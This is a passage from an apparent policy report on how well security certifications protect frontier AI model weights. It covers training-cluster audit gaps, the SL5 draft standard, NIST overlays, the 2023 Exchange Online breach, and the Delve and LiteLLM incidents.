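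Checkpoints are perhaps the easiest gap in an audit's scope to overlook. Hardware in a large cluster fails every day, sometimes every hour, so the developer regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a failure. A 90-day training run with hourly checkpoints would produce 2,160 full copies of the weights, and the last few would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. An audit that covered only the storage for finished models would miss all of these copies.

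Detecting an intruder is harder in a training cluster than in an office because the monitoring tools that companies use in offices may not keep up with the cluster's internal traffic. Responding to an alert is also expensive. If a cluster has 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, stopping it for a day to investigate would cost $2.4 million, and the alert might be false. A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that staff followed the company's procedure for alerts, but the procedure may let training continue during an investigation.

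The last gap concerns physical emanations. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use varies with its work, so a spy with the right equipment may be able to recover some of the data. Governments shield rooms that handle classified information, but the Foundation found that data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection elsewhere. An attacker would struggle to collect terabytes of weights this way, but an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long and could decrypt a copy of the weights stolen by other means.

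### Where the existing standards still work

The Foundation considers many of the control families in existing standards directly applicable, and it explicitly rejects the conclusion that the standards are wrong or insufficient in general. It does so with good reason, because an attacker who wants the weights may well start outside the cluster, with an employee's laptop, the login system or the repository that holds the training code. The routines that auditors check are as useful for protecting these systems at an AI developer as at a bank.

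Closing some of the six gaps would also take little new technology. The Foundation advises developers to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strong access controls, and to isolate the network that links the management controllers. A developer could include both in the scope of its next SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit, and the auditor would know how to test them. But neither framework specifically prompts the developer or the auditor to consider checkpoints. Traffic between the chips is a harder problem because there are no points where a security team could inspect it.

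The Foundation compared documents with a type of building. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it does not show how often attackers could use them. The comparison also assumes a single owner, so it leaves out rented clusters, where developers keep many of their weights. Renting adds other risks. For example, Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears a chip's memory properly between customers, the next customer may be able to read what is left. They reach the same general conclusion as the Foundation, that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own.

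Developers can currently treat a cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, so auditors have no common basis for judging a cluster's security. The Foundation recommends writing an overlay, which is a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls. The overlay would start from the controls that NIST recommends for high-impact systems.

### The SL5 draft standard

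The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published a partial overlay of this kind a month after the Foundation's report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to reach SL5, RAND's level for resisting the top-priority operations of the strongest states. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on 4 June but kept it at version 0.1. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its named contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, although being named does not imply endorsement.

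Thiergart and colleagues link their requirements to about 40 existing controls, nearly all from NIST SP 800-53. This supports the Foundation's view that the old catalogues still apply, even against the strongest attackers. But many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, so listing a control doesn't show how strict the safeguard is, and neither does meeting a SOC 2 criterion. The control on exfiltration, for instance, lets the organisation choose how often to run tests.

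### An isolated network with weight enclaves

An SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network contains "weight enclaves", more tightly isolated areas for systems that need the weights themselves, for example to train, run or study a model. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and run code there interactively. They and AI models doing research run experimental code elsewhere in the network.

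Each enclave must fit in one facility, and developers may not connect two enclaves by network. Staff who need to move out more data than an enclave's outgoing limit allows must carry it on encrypted physical media. The ban on connecting enclaves conflicts with an industry trend towards training one model across distant data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft does this over dedicated fibre. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible, and suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier. They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. For links between less sensitive parts of the network, they require two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

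An ordinary certificate would show very little about any of this. A SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor could confirm that an enclave was separate from other networks if the developer put the enclave in scope and listed the separation as a control. But an SL5 network contains no publicly accessible systems, so an audit that covers only customer products, as OpenAI's published scopes do, would leave out the enclaves. Even with the enclaves in scope, the certificate could look the same whether the developer cut every outside connection or put a firewall on each.

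### A physical limit on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues also require hardware that caps how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Anthropic already limits outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, but a cap built into hardware should hold even if an intruder controls all the software inside and nobody has noticed. The time a thief needs is at least the size of the stolen file divided by the cap.

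The table gives times for weights of three terabytes and, because RAND advises allowing for compression, for a copy a tenth of that size. The last column shows how much ordinary text could leave at the same speed, assuming six bytes per word.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the full weights | Time to copy a compressed version | Text that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 4 weeks | 3 days | 200,000 words per second |
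| 100 kilobits per second | 7.6 years | 9 months | 2,000 words per second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 76 years | 7.6 years | 200 words per second |

The strictest of these caps would make stealing the weights take years, but would also hamper the developer. A handful of AI models running at once can write 200 words per second, and a developer automating its research would want to run thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a cap. The developer could strip out a model's reasoning and send only the answer, summarise results inside the enclave, or move systems that need a lot of data into it. It could also have the most capable model write only high-level plans, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. If that stopped being true, the developer would need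 other controls.

A hardware cap is well suited to auditing. The auditor can inspect the device, test its speed and check that every cable leaving the enclave passes through such a device. Tracing the cables matters most, since data could bypass the cap through a single forgotten connection. As with RAND's output limits, a reader would also need to know the speed limit. The draft doesn't set one and lists the right threshold among its open questions.

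### Two-person access and five levels of vetting

The third requirement concerns insiders. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. The obligations grow with the level. Staff at level 3 must report foreign contacts, those at level 4 must give notice of travel, and those at level 5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company rescreens people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. RAND asked for rescreening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, even at SL3, but the SL5 draft also includes continuous monitoring.

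Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a level 5 custodian. The developer must enforce this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Only level 5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

Suppose 50 people can approve operations on the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%, and the chance that at least two do is about 9%. Requiring two people therefore helps a lot in this example, but it would help less against an intelligence agency that deliberately recruited a second person after the first.

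An ordinary audit can test this requirement better than the other two, because approvals and background checks leave records. Those records don't establish whether the checks would catch a trained spy. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether a developer can reach SL5 without the government's help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also make some of the monitoring they describe hard to carry out, and they have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

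### NIST's overlays and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

NIST is writing its own overlays, which auditors would probably take more seriously than a draft from a non-profit group. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a series of overlays for five uses of AI and lists model weights among the components to protect. The project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant to weight theft.

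NIST's overlays are running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June and planned to finish the series in 2027. By 20 October 2026, it had listed an annotated outline but no public draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. It includes the control on exfiltration but assumes that the AI system needs only NIST's moderate-impact controls, a lower starting point than the Foundation recommends. NIST has said it may revise that assumption. A moderate baseline is reasonable for a company that screens job applicants but would be a poor fit for a cluster training a frontier model.

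NIST has also completed an overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, which tailors 60 controls and is the closest finished document to an AI cluster standard. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it. Their draft, whose comment period closed on 25 September 2026, analyses threats and suggests solutions but does not list controls to audit. It also does not cover the building, the supply chain or the staff, which it leaves to separate work.

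The guidelines now available to auditors are the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which advise an auditor to obtain any SOC 2, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 reports and confirm that their scope includes "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure". This is a small step, but it addresses the most basic weakness in how developers cite certificates. For a scope like OpenAI's, the auditor would have to ask what other evidence covered training.

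Under the guidelines, the auditor should also obtain a full inventory of models before choosing a sample and compare it with the logs of training jobs, which could reveal an unregistered model. Developers should sign weights and checkpoints and validate them before deployment. A signature lets the developer detect changes to a file but does not prevent copying. Much of the adversarial testing in the guidelines concerns attacks on a model's behaviour through its inputs, so a developer could do well on it without anyone having tried to steal the weights.

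### Who could audit a training cluster

Firms that issue SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates could start with the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines. They could also audit against parts of the SL5 draft, since a company can list its own controls for SOC 2 and take controls from any source for ISO 27001. FedRAMP assessors already know NIST SP 800-53 well. But few of these firms are likely to have people who can also judge whether a chip isolates its memory properly or a room leaks radio signals. An audit of the whole cluster would probably need a mixed team that includes skilled attackers to test whether the weights could be stolen.

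The SL5 draft doesn't create a certification scheme or a way to accredit auditors. Its rules for secure rooms come from those for US intelligence facilities, which government officials accredit. A private developer may not have access to such an official, so Thiergart and colleagues let its own chief security officer or site security manager approve the rooms. This approval is less independent than an ordinary SOC 2 audit, even though SL5 is the highest security level. They list as an open question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

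Other open questions concern technology that developers can't yet buy. Training data from outside may contain hidden attacks, and nobody knows how to reliably detect those made by sophisticated attackers. The draft requires developers to isolate this data until it passes screening, and to invest in better detection. It also calls for AI chips that protect the weights even from the server that houses the chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and the protections in commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

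## The 2023 Exchange Online breach: a certified provider against a state

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. Microsoft cited the same kinds of certificate that AI developers cite now, and attackers of this kind are the most likely to want a leading model's weights. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a group of US officials and private security experts that investigated major incidents, consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

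### A stolen key and forged tokens

When someone signs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system checks who they are and issues a token, which the email service accepts in place of another login. The identity system signs each token with a secret key so that other systems can verify that it is genuine. Anyone else who has the key can sign tokens in any user's name without that user's password.

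The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for the mailboxes of companies and governments, which use a separate identity system. But Microsoft had started listing the valid keys for both systems in one place, at customers' request, and had not adequately updated its token-checking software to distinguish between the two kinds of key. With the key and this flaw, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account.

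The group used this power selectively. Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and a congressman. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. The alert had produced false alarms before, but when it went off on 16 June 2023, the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department learned that it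 was a victim too, Microsoft could switch the log on but could not recover records from the weeks when it had been off.

Microsoft shut the group out by the end of June. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

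### The certificates Microsoft held

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Information Security Management Standards* (2023) is a compliance page dated 19 May 2023, four days after the first known access. It lists Exchange Online as in scope for ISO 27001, along with Azure Active Directory, the identity system for organisations. Both the commercial and the government versions were in scope.

Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on its Azure cloud covers October 2022 to September 2023, which includes the whole known intrusion. The auditor, Deloitte, found four exceptions and gave a clean opinion in November 2023, four months after Microsoft had disclosed the breach. The audited system included Azure Active Directory but not the Office 365 services, which include Exchange Online. Microsoft says Office 365 has its own SOC 2 Type 2 reports, which probably already covered Exchange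 Online in 2023.

Read's *Assessment Report*, from an ISO 27001 audit, notes that by February 2025 Microsoft's certification tracker also listed the US government's FedRAMP scheme for Microsoft 365, the family of services that includes Exchange Online. This does not establish Exchange Online's FedRAMP status in 2023.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer identity system, whose coverage is the least clear. The Azure report lists four identity services for customers, and this system is not among them, although it could have been one of the internal services behind them. The attack combined the key with a flaw in how another system checked tokens, so an auditor who examined either system alone could have missed the danger.

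A clean opinion can be correct even if the period it covers includes a serious breach. Deloitte assessed the controls Microsoft had listed for the systems in scope, and warned that people can make mistakes and get around controls. A customer who read only the opinion would not have learned that a state had been forging Microsoft's tokens for weeks.

### The key that Microsoft never retired

The old key was the failure an ordinary audit was best placed to catch. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company changed its consumer signing keys rarely and by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them at all, after a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage. It had automated the process for organisations' accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so before the intrusion. It also had no alert to warn staff that a key was too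 old.

Azure's SOC 2 report describes procedures for rotating keys (replacing them periodically) and deactivating old ones, so an auditor would know how to test this if the consumer system were in scope. An auditor who asked for records of recent key changes might have found none to sample, while a request for every key that still worked would have turned up one from 2016, years past its planned retirement.

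An ISO 27001 auditor could have asked who decided to stop replacing the keys and who accepted the risk. Microsoft would have had a reasonable answer, because the manual process had just contributed to an outage and the company planned to replace it. If the right manager had signed off on the decision and it met Microsoft's own risk criteria, the auditor would have had no nonconformity to report. The Cyber Safety Review Board could judge the decision itself, and it found that Microsoft had not prioritized security in proportion to the threat.

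### The flaw and the missing alarm

An audit would probably not have found the flaw that let a token signed with a consumer key open an organisation's mailbox, because the faulty change could have passed every required review and test. Finding the flaw required trying such a token on a company account. Microsoft commissioned a penetration test of Azure at least once a year, but a tester would have needed a suitable consumer key and a reason to try it on a company account.

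Microsoft also failed to notice that its systems were accepting tokens it had never issued. Its SOC 2 report describes automatic logging and alerts for unauthorised activity, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifically requires a company to detect forged tokens.

Other cloud providers had defences against this attack. Google redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009, in a campaign that investigators have linked to the same group. Where it can, Google now records every credential it issues and checks later requests against that record, so a forgery would fail even with a valid signature. Amazon's system ties each signature to one specific action. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that each protection it recommended was already in use at one or more major providers. Amazon's cloud has SOC 2 reports, as Microsoft's does, so a customer comparing the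 two companies' certifications would have had little chance of seeing this difference.

A proper audit would have examined the other main failures only in part:

| Failure | What an auditor could have checked | What the audit would probably have left open |
|---|---|---|
| One key could sign tokens for every consumer account | Who had permission to use the key | Whether one key should open so many accounts |
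| Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the group took the key | Whether staff kept logs for as long as company policy required | Whether that was long enough to investigate an old theft |
| After buying another company in 2020, Microsoft gave network access to an engineer whose device the group had already compromised | Whether staff made the checks that the procedure for acquisitions called for | Whether those checks would find a state's software |
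| Managers gave security too little priority | Board oversight, risk assessments and training | What managers do when security conflicts with new features or uptime |

The compromised device gave the group access to Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. Microsoft suspects that this access led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* for April 2021 to March 2022 covers Azure during those months, so the earlier intrusion also took place during an audited period.

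### What the Board asked of FedRAMP and NIST

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the US government's rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore follow the rules in full and still have the weaknesses that Storm-0558 used. The Board did not assess Microsoft's SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audits.

It asked NIST to revise its SP 800-53 catalogue to better account for attacks on cloud identity systems, and to keep adding and removing controls as threats change. NIST's planned overlays for AI and the SL5 draft both build on that catalogue, so better controls on signing keys would help AI developers too.

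The Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorisations, starting with the most widely used and sensitive services, and set up a group of technical advisers. It also wanted government security experts to conduct special reviews of particular services in high-impact situations, and the results to affect whether a service keeps its authorisation. It recommended that FedRAMP require providers to log access to sensitive business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers the logs at no extra cost.

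Two further recommendations address the weakness of certificates more directly. The first is that the bodies that write identity standards should plan for advanced state attackers who target a provider's core identity system, so that the standards would name a class of attacker. The second is that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, should check every year which recommended protections each major provider has and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. A customer could then have seen that one provider checks tokens against a record of those it issued and another does not.

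Before the Board reported, Microsoft fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys, improved its monitoring and, in November 2023, announced a company-wide security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reports "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. He sat on the Board, so he had no obvious reason to favour the company. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The group also reached some source code and internal systems.

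The audits continued much as before. In February 2025, three auditors spent five days checking Microsoft 365 against five ISO standards, including ISO 27001. They interviewed staff, reviewed presentations, emails and screenshots, and reported no nonconformities. The certificate did not cover Azure Active Directory, which the covered services depend on.

The auditors also recorded that Microsoft 365's risk register contained no severe risks. Microsoft scores each risk from 1 to 5 for harm, likelihood and the opportunity to improve controls, then multiplies the scores and calls the risk severe if the product is at least 100. A state intrusion that scored 5 for harm and 3 for likelihood could reach at most 5 × 3 × 5 = 75, so it could not be rated severe. Microsoft may have good reasons for this scale, but "no severe risks" is weak evidence about an attack that is uncommon and very damaging.

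### How much one breach can prove

The breach shows that certified providers do not reliably keep states out. Few people would say outright that they do, but a developer that cites certificates when discussing state attackers may give readers that impression.

The breach does not show that certificates are worthless. The audits may have led Microsoft to fix many weaknesses that other attackers would have used, and public reports would not record the breaches this prevented. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison with similar providers that had no certificates and faced similar attackers. Large cloud providers without certificates are probably too rare to study, and the known breaches of uncertified firms can't serve as that comparison.

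Hindsight also makes the old key look more obvious than it was. Microsoft runs an enormous number of systems, and an auditor with a few weeks would have had to choose this one to examine. The case is better evidence of how certificates fall short than of how often they do. A good audit could have found that the key was old, but finding the flaw and the missing alarm would have required someone to attempt the attack.

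### From signing keys to model weights

The biggest difference between the stolen key and a model's weights is size. A signing key usually takes up no more than a few kilobytes. Under the 10-kilobit-per-second cap, three terabytes of weights would take 76 years to transfer, but a two-kilobyte key would take less than two seconds. A developer can therefore use such a cap to slow the theft of its weights, which Microsoft could not have done for its key.

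But the security of the weights depends on small secrets like that key. Someone who can forge tokens doesn't have to steal an employee's password or physical security key, because the mail service, or a weight store, relies on the identity system to have checked them already. The forger could also defeat two-person approval by making a token for each approver. To prevent this, a developer could require each approver to sign the request itself with a separate device, so that taking over the login system would not be enough. An auditor who found two recorded approvals for every grant of access would not learn whether the developer required these signatures.

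A developer has one advantage over Microsoft in detecting an intruder, because only a limited set of people and programs should ever read a frontier model's weights, while Exchange Online handles mail for a vast number of people using many different programs. The developer could list the people and programs allowed to read the weights, then set an alert for anything else that opens the files and investigate when it goes off. The State Department did roughly this with its mailboxes. The developer could have an auditor check that the alert exists and hire an attacker to test whether it goes off.

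Microsoft also had customers who could monitor their own mailboxes, and one of them, the State Department, raised the alarm. Nobody outside an AI developer and its cloud providers can see who reads the weights, so if their monitoring fails, an outsider is unlikely to alert them to a breach.

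## The Delve allegations and the LiteLLM compromise

Readers of Microsoft's SOC 2 reports could at least assume that Deloitte had carried out the tests, but in March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a company that helps others prepare for security audits, of supplying hundreds of customers with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates without real audits. Days later, criminals planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to AI models. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its certificates through Delve. The press soon treated the two stories as one, but a real audit would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

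### The allegations and Delve's denial

Delve sells software that collects audit evidence and supplies ready-made policies, and it can connect customers with an auditor. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts its valuation at $300 million. The accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long post by people who say they work for Delve's customers. They say they began investigating after a few hundred customers received an email saying that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were nearly identical and shared a typo, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a secondhand account hostile to Delve.

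DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. In a genuine audit, the auditor designs the tests, examines the evidence and then reaches a conclusion. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's software supplied minutes for board meetings that never took place and offered every customer the same ten risks. Customers could publish a web page listing their safeguards before they had done any work, and one such page listed a penetration test that the customer never had.

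According to the post, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If that is accurate, the testers would have earned at most $30 an hour, and only if none of the fee went to the two audits.

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. According to TechInformed, Delve says that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. This is partly plausible because SOC 2 reports share a structure and much of their wording, and two small companies that use the same cloud provider may well have similar controls. Templates would be a poor explanation for matching test results or for a system description that could fit any company, so which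 parts of the 493 reports match matters more than how many reports match.

Four days after the denial, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, then cut ties with it, according to WeMoral and *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. WeMoral also reports a subsequent class action. Several customers said they were moving to rival platforms. By early December 2026, there seems to have been no criminal charge, court ruling or disciplinary finding from the accounting profession, so the allegations remain unproven. Oliver's commentary on the case, *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, calls it "assurance fraud" if the allegations hold up. He had not verified them but thought them specific enough to take seriously.

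Delve's customers may have been victims, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may still be liable for them.

### What keeps an auditor honest

The AICPA's rules for this kind of work require an auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. As DeepDelver summarises them, the auditor may not take on management's responsibilities or argue the client's case, and must reach its own conclusions. So a company that designs the safeguards may not also judge them. If Delve did write the conclusions, the firms that signed them broke these rules, even if the safeguards worked.

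State licensing boards and peer review are supposed to enforce the rules. In a peer review, accountants from another firm examine a selection of an auditor's past work, including the working papers that record what the auditor tested. The reviewers should notice conclusions that no test supports. But they review work only after it is finished, so customers may have relied on a bad report for a long time before anyone examines it. An accreditation body oversees an ISO 27001 certifier only if the certifier chose to seek accreditation.

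Clients choose and pay their own auditors, which works against all of this. A start-up that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale wants it to be fast, cheap and clean. A strict auditor delays the sale and may lose next year's work, while a lenient one rarely suffers because its mistakes mostly harm the report's readers, who didn't choose or pay it and may never find out.

A platform that refers customers to auditors can make this pressure much stronger. An auditor that gets 300 clients from one platform risks losing 300 fees, rather than one, if it objects to the platform's templates. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients used one of two audit firms over a six-month period. Delve has confirmed that it offered auditors from its own network, which is not improper in itself. Anthropic addresses the same problem with its condition that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports should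 not depend entirely on work from AI companies.

The alleged fraud would also have been hard for any single customer to spot, because one report with standard wording and a clean result looks normal. People saw the pattern only after a leak let them compare hundreds of reports. The AICPA or a state board could make the same comparison by collecting every report a firm issued in a year and checking that the parts that should differ between reports actually do.

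False certificates also make honest ones weaker evidence, unless readers can tell which auditors are reliable. In the earlier invented example, 198 of the 200 developers that could keep out opportunists held a certificate, and so did 240 of the 800 that could not. A certified developer therefore had about a 45% chance of being able to keep them out, compared with 20% for all developers. Suppose a quarter of the 560 weak developers without a certificate now buy one from an auditor who passes everyone. That adds 140 holders, and the chance for a certified developer falls to 198 ÷ 578, or about 34%.

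### How LiteLLM came to ship malicious code

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software use more than 100 AI models through one interface. The company behind it had 17 employees, according to a Toolradar profile. The company said on its website that it was SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified. DigitalToday, citing TechCrunch, says the company had hired Delve twice to obtain certification.

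On 24 March 2026, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) announced in *Security Update* that two LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software, were compromised. They believed the attack had come through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in the automated system that tests, builds and publishes its software. Such systems often hold the credentials needed to publish a new version, so an attacker who tampered with the scanner could steal them and publish a malicious version under the project's name.

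The group blamed for the attack, TeamPCP, used this method repeatedly. Krebs (2026) explains in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* that malware in one programming tool infected the computers of people who wrote other tools and stole the credentials for publishing those tools. Users who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components and did not use the malicious releases.

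Estimates of the damage vary with what they count. The malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Australian investigators say TeamPCP's whole campaign compromised over 1,000 organisations, exposed more than half a million credentials and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The 2,500 and 1,000 figures can both be right, because many organisations whose credentials leaked may never have suffered an intrusion.

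Mercor, a supplier that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, said it was hit by a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise, according to a TechCrunch headline listed by Toolradar. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI as a victim of the wider campaign, though the attackers may not have reached it through LiteLLM. The attackers reportedly stole credentials and data, but there are no reports that they stole weights.

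On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both men were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The allegations are unproven, but if they are correct, the people behind one of the year's most damaging campaigns were criminals working for money, a much weaker class of attacker than the state group that broke into Exchange Online.

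### Whether an honest audit would have helped

Nothing in LiteLLM's account connects the March attack to the quality of Delve's work. An honest auditor might have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour, since vulnerability scanning is a control that companies list for SOC 2. The auditor would have correctly confirmed that the scanner ran on every build.

Preparing for a demanding audit might have led LiteLLM to protect its build system better. Pinning every tool to an exact version, as its Docker image did for its components, could have kept out a newly tampered scanner, and an auditor can easily check for this. But neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifically requires it. A questionnaire sent to the scanner's makers before the attack would probably have revealed no problems.

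On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would recertify for both standards with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors. Its new SOC 2 Type 2 report came out on 8 September. Six weeks later, on 21 October, LiteLLM published malicious code again. The release stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

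*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. The attacker found a credential there that gave full control of all the company's code on GitHub, and used it to steal two engineers' credentials.

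Publishing a release normally required one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker, who had taken over the organisation owner's account, could have removed the stricter rule anyway, but probably preferred a less noticeable method.

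An auditor who sampled release approvals would have found the two required approvals on the malicious release. Two-person approval for access to model weights has the same weakness if it depends on ordinary logins. Requiring a separate device for each approver helps only if nobody can turn that requirement off from a single account.

An auditor could have caught the forgotten key by testing whether each key due for revocation still worked. The master key still worked on 8 September, when LiteLLM announced its new report. But LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* does not give the audited period or systems, and the key belonged to an experimental tool that may have been out of scope. If so, the auditor may have done everything properly and had no reason to check that key.

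LiteLLM had also paid for more direct tests. After the March attack, it hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway and began rewarding outsiders who reported flaws (LiteLLM, 2026). These efforts found vulnerabilities, including a critical one, and the company fixed them. But skilled testing, like a certification audit, doesn't protect systems outside its scope, and the October attacker came in through an internal tool and the release process.

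Attacks like these matter for model weights because AI developers depend heavily on open-source Python software. The October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. On a machine that can read the weights, it could have had the same access as the training code. Checking the release's signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it. Testing every package in isolation before admitting it to the enclave that holds the weights would have had a better chance of catching the malware, and a cap on outgoing data would have slowed a theft even if the package got through.

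### What a reader can check

False certificates can also weaken genuine audits. If an AI developer's procedure requires a SOC 2 report from every supplier, its auditor can record that the control worked after finding a report for each supplier sampled. A fabricated report would pass that test unless someone had read it critically. The developer's staff therefore need to assess what each report says, and outsiders who rely on the developer's own certificate have to do the same with less information.

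| What to check | What it can reveal | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's name | Whether anyone identifiable stands behind the result | Readers of the SOC 2 report or the ISO 27001 certificate; everyone else only if the company publishes it |
| The auditor's standing | Whether a SOC 2 auditor has a licence, or an ISO 27001 certifier has accreditation | Anyone who knows the name, through licensing boards and accreditation bodies |
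| The scope and period | Whether the audit covered the systems that hold the weights, and when | Readers of the report or certificate; some companies publish a summary |
| The exceptions | Which controls failed, and how badly | Readers of the full SOC 2 report; ISO 27001 findings normally stay with the company |
| The description of the tests | Whether the auditor examined this company's actual systems | Readers of the full SOC 2 report |
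| The auditor's working papers | Whether the auditor did the tests | The auditor and those who oversee it |

An outsider who sees only a website badge can check almost none of this. In its September announcement, LiteLLM says an "independent auditor" validated the work but does not name the auditor. Customers can request the report through the company's portal. OpenAI's public list of audited products and dates is more useful, but it does not show the exceptions.

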